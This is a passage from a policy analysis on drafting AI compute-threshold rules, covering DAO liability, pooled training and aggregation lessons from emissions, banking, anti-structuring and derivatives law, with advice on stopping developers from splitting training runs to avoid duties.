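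The CFTC won its case against Ooki DAO by default in June 2023, after nobody appeared to defend the DAO. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) classified the DAO as an unincorporated association, which made it a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The judge imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned further violations and ordered the website removed, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also required web-hosting and domain-name companies to shut the site down.

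### How far the case applies to training networks

The judge's reasoning about control applies well to a network whose members can vote to change the training plan, replace the software that selects contributions or end the run, because those powers resemble the administrator keys. The reasoning applies poorly to contributors who only supply chips, and it may not apply at all to software that nobody can change.

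The case is also a weak precedent. Nobody defended the DAO, so the judge took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. A network that hired lawyers could contest such allegations. The outcome depended, too, on the wording of the Commodity Exchange Act, which includes associations in its definition of a person. The AI Act's list of who can be a provider includes any "other body," which could plausibly cover a DAO. SB 53 does not define "person," so California would have to rely on other state law. A new statute can settle the question by listing unincorporated associations among the persons it covers.

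The comparison is weakest on remedies. Closing a website makes it harder for the public to use a trading platform, but it doesn't remove copies of a model that contributors have already downloaded. A court could do more during the training run by ordering the coordinators to stop combining contributions. For a training network, the duties and the power to enforce them therefore have to be in place before the run starts.

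Winning a case against an organization also doesn't settle who pays. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the judgment held no member personally liable. The CFTC had held the founders liable in the separate settlement, partly because they had voted their tokens and so counted as members of the DAO.

Mersinger (2022), a CFTC commissioner, objected to that in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*. She agreed that the agency could charge a DAO, but not that voting should make someone liable for everything the DAO did. In her example, two people hold tokens, and only one of them votes on a single matter unrelated to the law. The voter becomes liable for all the DAO's violations, while the other holder does not. The rule would even discourage people from voting for the DAO to obey the law. Under this rule, a contributor to a training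 network who voted to add a safety test would be worse off than one who never voted.

Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires that a person knew about the wrongdoing and intentionally helped. That standard also suits software authors and large contributors in a training network, because it depends on what each person knew and did. But aiding and abetting is harder to prove than membership, and the charge would rarely reach an anonymous participant.

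Private lawsuits have put token holders at greater risk. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who lost $1.7 million in a phishing attack sued the DAO that became Ooki, and a federal court in San Diego allowed them to argue that the DAO was a general partnership. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) explains that partnership status would, in theory, make every token holder personally liable, even those with no control.

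In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California court took participation into account. It kept several investment firms in the case because the plaintiff alleged that they had helped to manage the DAO or intended to, according to *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* (Matsumura and Hopkins). It dismissed one firm because the complaint did not adequately describe its involvement. These rulings came early in the lawsuits, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither court had decided that anyone must pay.

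Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to. A contributor who receives a fixed price for computing looks like a supplier, while one who receives tokens with votes and a share of the profits looks more like a partner, even if both supply the same chips. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys tokens later could become liable for what the organization did earlier. The post proposes setting up a legal entity that protects investors.

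An AI law could require the people who approve the plan for a pooled run that will pass the threshold to register a legal entity as the lead party before the run starts. That entity would need the authority to stop the run and the money to pay for testing. Contributors could check a public list of registered runs before joining. Organizers could still ignore the requirement, but they would then be personally liable, and contributors would know they were joining an unregistered run.

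### The case for pooled training

Supporters of pooled training want people outside the largest technology companies to be able to build advanced models and own them collectively. Kryś and colleagues report the argument that this could keep individuals and whole countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. Outsiders can already use openly published models, but the companies that publish them decide what to build and can stop publishing. A pool that can train its own models depends less on those decisions.

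Pooled training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, that owners do not want to give to an AI company. With suitable methods, each owner trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. Kryś and colleagues think the results could reflect local needs better and help countries cooperate without sending data abroad.

How much power this would spread depends on who takes part. The hardware requirement for Covenant-72B excluded nearly everyone. If votes depend on how many tokens each participant holds, a few rich holders can control a network as firmly as shareholders control a company. The benefit is more convincing for universities, smaller companies and governments that already have some computing power but not enough to train a large model alone.

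Private data also makes the lead party's job harder, because it cannot describe data it has never seen. Contributors would have to take on part of the duty to summarize training data, each covering its own share, while the lead party tested the finished model for problems the hidden data might have caused.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall, but suggest that governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay far behind the frontier and defenses against misuse are good enough. Compute thresholds already allow for this to some extent. Covenant-72B, for example, is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If its coordinator put the model on the EU market under an open-source license that met the Commission's conditions, the coordinator would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but would have none of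 the extra duties that apply to the most advanced models.

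## Take lessons from emissions rules on dividing and combining sources

A lead party can answer for a training run only if the law specifies which sites, stages and contributors belong to that run. Air-pollution regulators have dealt with a similar problem for more than 40 years. A factory can have dozens of small boilers and chimneys. If a rule applies above a certain number of tons of pollution a year, whether it covers the factory depends on which boilers' emissions the regulator adds together.

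### The three-part test in the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, places heavier duties on "major" sources. Under the federal regulation *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (eCFR), a new plant in an area with fairly clean air is major if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons in listed industries such as steel and oil refining. A company needs a permit before it starts building a major source. A separate program, Title V, requires an operating permit, usually starting at 100 tons a year.

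Under the text in force in July 2026, several pieces of equipment count as one source if they meet three conditions:

- They belong to the same industrial group, which means that the first two digits of their industry codes match.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

eCFR's *Definitions*, which covers Title V, has nearly the same test. Suppose a steel company has two furnaces on one site, each able to emit 60 tons a year. Together they are a major source with 120 tons. If the furnaces were in different towns, or if unrelated companies owned them, each would count as a separate source below the threshold.

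The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the test in 1980, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts its history in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012). In 1979 another appeals court had told the EPA to combine activities according to considerations such as proximity and ownership. The EPA thought these two conditions alone would group activities that people ordinarily regard as separate, and it wanted the definition to match the common-sense idea of a plant. It considered adding a condition about how the activities worked together, but rejected this as "highly subjective" and used industry codes instead.

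Common control is the easiest of the three conditions to reuse for AI, since an affiliate clause serves the same purpose. Model lineage is a rough counterpart to the industrial group, because both separate an owner's related activities from its unrelated ones.

Adjacency has no good counterpart in AI training. Smoke from neighboring chimneys builds up in the same air whether or not the factories cooperate, so distance affects the harm. Training compute adds up only when it goes into the same model. Two distant sites can combine their compute by training the same weights, even though two unrelated models trained in one building don't amount to one larger model. An AI rule therefore needs something close to the condition that the EPA rejected.

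### How a court read "adjacent"

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied the plant through underground pipelines. The wells were spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant could emit just under 100 tons of the relevant pollutants a year, and adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have taken the total above that. Everyone agreed that the sites had a common owner and belonged to the same industrial group, so the case depended on whether they were adjacent.

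The EPA decided that they were, because the plant and wells were "truly interrelated." It had reasoned this way for decades. It had once combined a brewery with land six miles away that was integral to the brewery's operation, and had said that a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart could be one source because a pipeline connected them. It had also treated two gas terminals less than a mile apart as separate because they did not work together.

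The Sixth Circuit rejected the EPA's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness, and that the purpose of two activities does not change the distance between them. It added that the EPA had considered a test based on how activities function together in 1980, rejected it and never amended the rule to include it. The court sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough to be "adjacent" in the ordinary sense.

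Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She agreed that adjacency concerns distance, but argued that a working connection can help an agency decide whether a particular distance counts as close. She also noted that a dedicated pipeline physically joined Summit's sites. Her approach is reasonable for a well half a mile from the plant, but harder to defend for a mine 40 miles away, which few people would call adjacent. A company reading the rule could not have predicted the distance at which the EPA would stop treating sites as adjacent.

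The EPA at first did not intend to follow the decision outside the Sixth Circuit's four states (Bumpers and Williams, *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*, 2013). It then rewrote its definition of "adjacent" for oil and gas (Federal Register, *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas*, 2016). Oil and gas sites are now adjacent if they are on the same surface site, or if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. States may adopt the same wording for their Title V programs. Summit's nearest well was 500 feet from the plant, so if the two shared equipment, that well alone might make the plant a major source under the new definition. For other industries, the EPA's 2019 guidance also relies on physical proximity.

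The case shows that a rule's wording can limit which sites an agency may combine. An agency that called Microsoft's linked datacenters in Wisconsin and Georgia "adjacent" or "co-located" would risk losing in court, however closely the sites worked together. US courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies since 2012. If a legislature wants to combine sites because they train the same model, it should write that criterion into the statute.

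A test for AI training should still address the EPA's worry about subjectivity. An industry group argued in the Summit case that pipelines connect nearly every gas facility, so a test of working connection would have almost no limit. Networks also connect nearly every datacenter, so connection alone is a useless test for training. A regulator can instead check whether the sites exchange gradients or weights for one model, or supply data to train it. The developer's records will usually show this, whereas a regulator investigating a gas field has to judge how much one well depends on another.

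Slow rulings are a bigger problem for AI. The EPA took nearly five years to reach a final decision on Summit, whereas a large training run typically takes two to six months. Developers will therefore have to classify their own runs, and a regulator that rules on doubtful cases needs to do so within weeks.

### Projects divided over time

A plant can also grow in stages. An existing major source needs a new review if a project increases its emissions by a "significant" amount, which is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide. Suppose a refinery installs three burners in successive years, and each adds 30 tons a year. None needs a review as a separate project, but together they add 90 tons.

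The EPA combines such changes if they are "substantially related," an interpretation it published in 2009 and confirmed in 2018 after reconsidering it. Changes are substantially related if they have a technical or economic connection, for example if one would bring much less benefit without the other. Happening at the same time is not enough. The EPA presumes that changes at least three years apart are separate, but evidence can overcome this presumption. A company plan that describes all three burners as phases of one expansion would be strong evidence. The EPA presumes nothing about changes less than three years apart. The test is in EPA policy statements, not in the regulation itself.

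Companies sometimes benefit from combining changes. Under the eCFR text, a company counts decreases in emissions as well as increases when it calculates a project's effect. If the refinery shuts an old boiler that emitted 60 tons as part of the same project, the net increase from the three burners falls from 90 tons to 30, which is below the threshold. This gives the company a reason to define its project broadly. The EPA proposed changes to this kind of accounting in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2024), but the July 2026 eCFR text still counted both increases and decreases. That month a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by environmental groups to the EPA's rules on when modifications need review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

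The idea of a substantial relationship works well for AI. Pretraining and reinforcement learning of the same weights are clearly related, even if a developer gives them separate budgets and project names. So are two periods of training when the developer plans to stop just below a threshold and continue a few months later. Internal plans would be useful evidence here too. AI rules can also avoid the problem with decreases, because nothing a developer does later reduces the compute already used to train a model.

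The three-year presumption fits AI training poorly. A burner installed four years ago may have little to do with a new one, but a developer that continues training a four-year-old model still benefits from all the earlier training. The compute used for that earlier training should count however old it is. This would rarely be unfair to developers of new frontier models, because it would seldom change the result. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run from three years ago used less than 1 percent as much compute as a current one. A time limit makes more sense for looser connections, such as when a developer reuses an old dataset that it generated for another model.

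### Enforceable limits

The thresholds in the Clean Air Act depend on a plant's "potential to emit," which is the most it could emit under its physical and operational design. An engine that would emit 150 tons if it ran for all 8,760 hours in a year has a potential of 150 tons, even if the owner rarely runs it. If the owner accepts a binding permit limit of 5,000 hours a year, the potential falls to about 86 tons. Regulators call a plant that stays below the threshold by accepting such a limit a "synthetic minor" source.

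The regulation requires the limit to be "federally enforceable," although court decisions in the 1990s led the EPA to accept some limits that only a state can enforce. The plant must also keep records, such as a log of operating hours, so that an inspector can check whether it complied. Accepting a limit differs from splitting because the plant gives up some of its capacity to pollute.

A similar approach could help with rules on clusters. About 3,200 H100s running at full rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in a year. A rule based on potential would cover anyone who owned that many, including many companies that only use them to answer users' questions. Those companies could avoid duties meant for frontier developers by accepting an enforceable limit on how much compute any one training run may use. A developer could likewise commit to stopping at 8 × 10^25 operations.

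A limit on one datacenter does not prevent a developer from continuing elsewhere, so the limit has to cover all the compute the developer uses for the model. A breach also has lasting effects. If a power plant exceeds its permitted hours, a regulator can fine it and stop the excess emissions, but a model trained beyond its limit keeps any abilities it gained, and someone may already have copied the weights. A developer should therefore have to report well before it reaches the limit, when the regulator can still check the records or have the cloud provider stop the run.

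### The EU's 20-megawatt installations

The EU Emissions Trading System requires companies to surrender a tradable allowance for every ton of greenhouse gas they emit. It originally covered power plants and factories, which it regulates by installation. The EU's emissions trading directive defines an installation as a stationary technical unit where a listed activity takes place, along with any directly associated activities on the same site that have a technical connection to it and could affect emissions. Under this definition, a technical connection doesn't bring activities on different sites into the same installation.

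An installation that burns fuel is generally covered if its total rated thermal input (the rate at which it can take in energy from fuel) exceeds 20 megawatts. The operator adds up the inputs of all the units that burn fuel, such as boilers, turbines and furnaces, but leaves out any unit below 3 megawatts. Operators also left out units that burned only biomass until a 2023 amendment ended that exclusion. The directive now exempts a whole installation if more than 95 percent of its emissions, on average over a five-year period, come from biomass that meets the EU's criteria.

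Suppose a factory has boilers of 9 and 7 megawatts and three heaters of 2.5 megawatts each. Its total capacity is 23.5 megawatts, but only 16 count because the heaters are below the 3-megawatt minimum, so the factory is outside the system. If it adds a 5-megawatt turbine, the count rises to 21 and the factory is covered. Its permit then includes every unit that burns fuel, even the three heaters that did not count toward the threshold. The minimum also leaves a gap because, read literally, it gives a site with ten 2.9-megawatt boilers a countable capacity of zero.

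EU countries can exempt smaller installations from the emissions trading system. A site qualifies if it emitted less than 25,000 tons a year in each of the previous three years and, if it burns fuel, has a capacity below 35 megawatts. It must still face equivalent measures, such as a national carbon tax, and it returns to the system if its emissions later exceed the limit. For sites below 2,500 tons a year, a country can require only simplified monitoring.

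Drafters of AI rules could copy the way the permit expands once an installation is covered. A developer near the threshold should not have to search its records for every tiny fine-tuning job. Once a model is covered, though, the safety assessment should include all changes to it, because even a small amount of training can alter its behavior.

The minimum size is riskier. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, split among an average of about 17 contributors at a time, so a rule that excluded contributions below 10^23 operations would probably have counted none of them. A minimum can exempt small contributors from filing reports, but the coordinator still has to include their work in the total.

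Emissions and compute also accumulate differently for legal purposes. A plant that emits 90 tons every year stays below a limit of 100 tons a year indefinitely, but a model's training compute keeps growing if the developer continues to train it. If an AI law counted each calendar year separately, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that began in October could stay below a threshold of 10^26 in both years. The law therefore has to add up each model's training compute across years.

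### Regulating fuel suppliers instead

The EU is adding a second emissions trading system for road transport, buildings and smaller industrial sites. Tracking the emissions of every car and household boiler would be impractical, so the directive makes fuel suppliers responsible. Since 2025, they have had to monitor the emissions from the fuel they sell. EU lawmakers agreed late that year to postpone the start of trading from 2027 to 2028.

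This works because the carbon in fuel is predictable. A liter of diesel produces about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A supplier that sells a million liters is responsible for roughly 2,700 tons whether it sells to one trucking company or 10,000 drivers, so dividing a truck fleet among subsidiaries doesn't reduce the emissions covered.

Chip sellers and cloud providers are the AI equivalents of fuel suppliers. A rule on them is also hard to escape by splitting a training run, but a chip, unlike a liter of diesel, can be used for years on different tasks. Hours of rented computing are more like liters of fuel, though they can also be used for purposes other than training.

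The choice of regulated unit also depends on the rule's purpose. Drivers respond to a higher fuel price by driving less or buying a more efficient car, without filing anything. A tax on compute could reduce training in the same way, but it would not ensure that models are tested for dangerous capabilities, so the duty to test has to stay with developers.

Running both systems risks double counting. Some fuel goes to power plants and factories that already need allowances under the first system, so suppliers have to find out how customers will use the fuel they buy. In AI, a cloud provider and a developer could both report the same operations, so the regulator should add figures only from providers that served different parts of the run.

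### A Chinese program that regulated firms separately

Each of these rules leaves some activity outside its scope, and companies can respond by moving work there. In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this response in a Chinese energy-conservation program. The program, announced in 2006, covered 1,008 firms in nine industries. Each firm had used more than 180,000 tons of coal equivalent in 2004, and together they accounted for 47 percent of China's industrial energy use. Officials limited each firm's energy use but did not count energy used by its affiliates.

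Chen and colleagues compared the regulated firms with other large energy users that the government regulated only later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the program. Afterward, the regulated firms' energy use fell by about 13 to 16 percent relative to the others. They used less energy by producing less, and their output fell by about 10 to 23 percent, depending on the statistical method. Energy efficiency, which the government had hoped to raise by 20 percent, did not clearly improve.

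The researchers then used business registration records to find affiliates, including subsidiaries, shareholders and other firms those shareholders owned. They required a stake of at least 25 percent at each step. They matched unregulated affiliates in the same narrow industry with unrelated firms of similar size. After the program began, the affiliates' output rose by about 13 percent relative to the matched firms. Affiliates in other industries, which could not easily make the same products, showed no such increase. This makes it unlikely that the groups were growing faster for some other reason.

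A regulated firm had 2.45 of these affiliates on average, and each was about 19.3 percent of its size. The extra output was therefore worth

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6%

of the regulated firm's output. The regulated firms' own output had fallen by 14.5 percent in the comparable estimate, so the groups recovered about 41 percent of the loss through their affiliates. Unrelated firms also expanded, by 7 to 8 percent on average, as they took over some of the lost business.

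This made the program look more effective than it was. The comparison of firms implied savings of roughly 100 million tons of coal equivalent a year. Chen and colleagues estimated savings of about 48 million tons using an economic model that allowed for growth at affiliates and competitors. In their simulation, limiting each business group as a whole saved 10 percent more energy for the same increase in prices, because groups no longer had a reason to move production to less suitable affiliates. The simulation depends on assumptions about how firms compete, so the 10 percent figure is less certain than the evidence that production moved.

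The study is good evidence for applying an AI developer's affiliate clause to compute as well as revenue. Moving a training run could be much easier than moving steel production, because the Chinese affiliates were small and could not quickly build new furnaces, while a laboratory's sister company can rent the same chips the laboratory would have used. But the Chinese limits forced firms to cut production, which gave them a strong reason to use affiliates. Publishing a safety framework or reporting a run burdens a developer far less, so fewer companies may move their training. The incentive would be stronger if the law could delay or block a model.

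A group-wide rule would not stop unrelated firms from expanding. If strict duties led a large developer to train less, an independent competitor below the threshold might train more. An affiliate clause would not cover that competitor, and treating the two companies as one would make no sense.

The Chinese program also limited evasion in two ways. The government chose firms by their energy use in 2004, two years before it announced the program, so no firm could shrink to stay off the list. If a regulated firm later split, its energy target passed to the parts. An AI law can use the second idea by making a developer's duties follow its models and training operations into any new company. A fixed list like the program's, which kept the same firms for five years, would work less well for AI because a new laboratory can reach the frontier in less time than that.

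## Take lessons from financial rules on split transactions and corporate groups

China's energy program set a limit for each firm, so business groups moved production to affiliates that had none. Money is easier to move than steel production, since a customer can split a sum among several banks in an afternoon and a company can set up a subsidiary within days. US financial regulators have therefore written detailed rules on which amounts and which companies to add together.

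### Cash reports and the one-day total

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The law also allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers, according to the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but the Treasury put the duty on the bank alone. The bank is well placed to report because it has to count the cash anyway.

If the $10,000 reporting threshold applied to each deposit separately, a customer could avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that either cash in or cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must combine transactions across all its domestic branches and count weekend deposits toward the next business day.

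FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, applies this to companies. Separately incorporated businesses are presumed to be separate persons, even if they have the same owner. A bank can overcome that presumption with what it learns in the ordinary course of business, for example that two companies have the same staff and address, or that one regularly pays the other's bills. If two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank has to add the deposits together and report $11,000.

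The one-day period would be far too short for AI training, which takes months. A cloud provider would have to add up a customer's use over the whole run. FinCEN's presumption that sister companies are separate also suits cash better than compute. Two shops with one owner usually earn their cash independently, whereas a laboratory can easily give its sister company a copy of its weights. An AI rule should presume that sister companies work together unless they show that they work separately.

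The $10,000 threshold has not kept up with inflation. When the Treasury set it in the early 1970s, $10,000 bought what more than $75,000 buys now, so banks report many transactions that would have been too small to report then. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and allowances for banks' long-standing customers, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

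### What a person who splits a transaction must know

The one-day total does not cover deposits at different banks or on different days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that drug traffickers used such deposits to launder money in the early 1980s, and that several federal appeals courts held that this was not a crime. In 1986 Congress made it an offense to structure, or break up, a transaction to evade a bank's reporting duty. The offense depends on the person's purpose and has no minimum amount or time period.

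Waldemar Ratzlaf's case tested how much more a prosecutor had to prove. In October 1988 he lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and a week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without reporting it. It lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought a check for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

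According to the dissenting opinion, the checks were for $9,500 each. At some banks, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy one check apiece but canceled when the bank said it would have to file a report. The aggregation rule therefore worked within each bank, but no bank could see purchases made at the others.

Ratzlaf admitted splitting the payment to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four. The penalty applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law. Because the offense already required a purpose of avoiding the reports, the majority thought "willfully" had to require something more. It also pointed out that people split payments for innocent reasons. Someone might make small deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Many taxpayers legally gave $10,000 on December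 31 and another $10,000 the next day to stay within an annual limit on untaxed gifts.

Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions. Congress took the same view and removed the word "willfully" from the test for structuring in September 1994, after prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Since then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

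A drafter of an AI law can avoid that dispute by stating that an anti-avoidance rule requires only a purpose of escaping the duty. That purpose would still often be hard to prove, because developers usually have other reasons to divide training. Microsoft linked its Wisconsin and Georgia sites because of limits on land and power, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove any other motive. The law should therefore add together the compute at linked sites, whatever the developer intended. It can reserve the purpose test for penalties and for arrangements that the aggregation rule misses.

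### Disregarding a device instead of punishing it

US merger law deals with avoidance without creating a separate crime. Companies must notify the government before acquisitions above a certain size and wait while officials review them. Under a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, officials must disregard any transaction or "other device" that companies use for the purpose of avoiding this duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

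The regulation illustrates this with two companies that each want to put more than $50 million into a joint venture. One first creates a company with $3,000 in assets and sells half of it to the other for $1,500, a deal far too small to report. Both then invest the planned sums in it, relying on an exemption for buyers who already own half of a company. Although each step is exempt on its own, officials treat the whole sequence as the formation of a large joint venture and require both companies to file.

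This is a better model for most AI rules than the structuring offense. If a developer divides a project among unrelated contractors to stay below a threshold, the public mainly needs the developer to test the model, and a rule that disregards the division would require that. Prison sentences would add little and make engineers nervous about ordinary decisions. Officials can reverse an unreported merger, with some difficulty, but not the release of a model's weights, so a developer with an unusual arrangement should be able to ask for a ruling before training starts.

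### How BCCI changed the supervision of groups

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries, and for most of its life no regulator was responsible for the whole of it. Its holding company and one of its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg, the other subsidiary was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked in London. Until 1987 different firms audited the two subsidiaries. BCCI could hide losses by moving them between companies, because each regulator and auditor saw only some of the accounts. Regulators in several countries closed the bank in July 1991, after investigators had found massive fraud.

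Supervisors had already accepted in a 1983 international agreement that they should look at banking groups as a whole, but the BCCI case showed that this principle needed an enforceable condition. In 1992 the Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors, set minimum standards under which one home-country authority must supervise each international banking group on a consolidated basis, treating the group's companies as one. A host country that finds this supervision inadequate can restrict the bank's local business or refuse it entry. A 1991 US law likewise made consolidated supervision at home a general condition for foreign banks opening US branches. The European Union later required a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered office, so a bank run from London could no longer choose Luxembourg as its supervisor.

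An AI developer could, without deceiving anyone, divide a training run among subsidiaries in three countries so that each part falls below the local threshold. The Basel standards suggest giving one authority the figures for the whole run and letting the other countries insist on that arrangement. A country could bar a foreign developer from training at a local datacenter unless a regulator somewhere receives the group's figures for the entire run and can share them. Banking supervisors had a long-established forum where they could agree on this. AI regulators have only begun to build one, so a country that acts alone would have to require the developer to report the group's figures to it directly.

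### Ownership and influence

BCCI had also secretly acquired First American Bankshares, a banking group in Washington, D.C., by having other people hold the shares on its behalf. US bank law is suspicious of arrangements like this and does not define control by majority ownership alone. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if any of these is true:

- It owns or can vote at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, directly or through others.
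- It controls the election of a majority of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve finds, after offering a hearing, that it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

For decades investors had to guess what the Federal Reserve would regard as a controlling influence. In 2020 it published a set of presumptions, some of which combine the size of a stake with the business that the investor does with the bank:

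| Share of votes | Business with the investor that creates a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5 to just under 10 percent | 10 percent of the bank's annual revenue or expenses |
| 10 to just under 15 percent | 5 percent |
| 15 to just under 25 percent | 2 percent |
| 25 percent or more | None needed, because the stake itself amounts to control |

The presumptions also cover investors who accept nonvoting shares, since holding a third of the bank's total equity is enough to trigger one. An investor can try to rebut any presumption.

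This approach would settle the earlier example of a cloud company that owns 30 percent of a laboratory and supplies all its chips. American AI statutes leave that case open because they don't define "control." Under this approach, the cloud company controls the laboratory if its shares carry votes. With only 12 percent of the votes, it would still be presumed to control the laboratory, because chips make up far more than 5 percent of a frontier laboratory's expenses.

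The Federal Reserve's percentages would be too strict for AI, however. A bank can easily find another supplier of software or office space, so a large contract with a shareholder is a warning sign. Only a few companies can supply enough chips for frontier training, and many of them invest in their customers. If every supplier with 5 percent of the votes counted as a controller, one small laboratory could have several parents, each with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. A drafter could keep the 25 percent test and, when a supplier holds a smaller stake, require only that the parties disclose their agreement.

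### Two formulas for adding up a group

After using a control test to determine which companies belong together, a regulator needs to know what to add up across them. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator that sued Ooki DAO, has two rules that specify this in different ways.

Position limits cap how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat, so that nobody can corner the market. A trader has to count as its own the positions of every account whose trading it controls and of every account or company in which it owns at least 10 percent. The whole position counts, not just the owner's share. Traders who act together under an agreement also count as one, even if they have no common owner.

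For example, a company might hold 600 contracts under a limit of 1,000 and own 12 percent of a fund that holds 500. The company's total would be 1,100, which is over the limit. If it owned 9 percent of the fund and had no say in the fund's trading, its total would be 600.

A 10 percent stake often brings no influence over trading, so the CFTC exempts companies that trade independently. Neither company may know about the other's trading decisions. They must have separately developed trading systems, separate staff for trading decisions, and written procedures that keep trading information apart. They may not share risk systems that would reveal each other's trades. If the fund in the example meets these conditions, the positions of 600 and 500 count separately.

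The swap-dealer rule uses a stricter ownership test and has no exemption of this kind. A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments, for instance a fixed interest rate for a variable one. A company that deals in swaps has to register once its dealing over the previous 12 months passes a threshold, which the CFTC fixed at $8 billion in 2018. The figure refers to the face value of the contracts, and it includes dealing by every company that controls the dealer, is under its control or shares a controller with it:

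group total = own dealing + dealing by all unregistered affiliates

If three sister companies each deal in $3 billion of swaps, the group total is $9 billion and all three are over the threshold, although none would be by itself. The total excludes affiliates that have already registered, so once one sister registers, the other two have a total of $6 billion and can stay unregistered.

For training compute, a drafter can combine parts of both rules. Common control is a better ownership test than a 10 percent stake, since a minority investor rarely decides what a laboratory trains. The exemption for independent trading is also worth copying, because two subsidiaries that share no weights, training data, code or research staff are not working on one model, and their compute should not be added together. Like traders, the companies would have to set up the separation in advance and keep evidence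 of it.

Leaving out registered affiliates would be a mistake in AI regulation, because an unregistered company can continue training the weights that a registered affiliate produced. Swaps differ because one dealer's contracts do not make another dealer's contracts riskier.

### What banks do near a threshold

Companies respond to thresholds, and some of the clearest evidence comes from banks. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed several new burdens on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including a cap on the fee a bank can charge a merchant for a debit card payment. The average fee in 2009 was 44 cents. The cap, which took effect in 2011, limited the fee to about 24 cents on a $40 purchase. A bank whose customers made 50 million such payments a year would lose about $10 million a year by crossing the threshold. Banks often earn around 1 percent of their assets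 a year, so a bank with $10 billion in assets could lose a tenth of its profit.

The economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao found that after the act, there were more banks just below its size thresholds than the rest of the distribution would predict. They used the size of this cluster to estimate how much the rules cost, because a bank that gives up a lot of growth to stay small must expect the rules to be expensive. The estimated costs were substantial, but well below what banks had reported. AI regulators could use the same method to check developers' complaints about the cost of a rule, although there may be too few frontier developers for a reliable estimate.

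The date of measurement also matters. Whether the fee cap applies depends on the combined assets of a bank and its affiliates at the end of the calendar year, so a bank could hold more than $10 billion all autumn and still qualify as small on December 31. The US consumer finance regulator starts supervising a bank only after the bank has reported more than $10 billion for four quarters in a row, which is harder to avoid with a brief sale of assets.

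The largest banks have a stronger reason to shrink at the end of the year. The Federal Reserve scores each one's importance to the financial system, largely from year-end figures, and the score determines how much extra capital the bank must have. Moving up one step typically adds half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, or $5 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of them. Berry, Khan and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2020 that these banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by reducing their derivatives contracts.

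Munyan measured a similar effect at the ends of quarters in a 2015 paper for the US Office of Financial Research. Foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from an important US market for short-term loans, about a tenth of the whole market, and came back soon afterward. Many of them calculated their leverage from the last day of the quarter. US banks, which had to use daily averages, had much less reason to withdraw.

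A firm's size or a cluster's capacity can shrink temporarily for a reporting date, but cumulative training compute cannot. An owner could disconnect part of a cluster on that date, so a drafter should use the highest capacity during the period or an average over it. Developers may also bunch just below a compute threshold, since 9.5 × 10^25 operations produce a model about as capable as 10^26 do. A regulator could ask for a short notice from anyone above half the threshold, which would take little effort and show whether developers were bunching.

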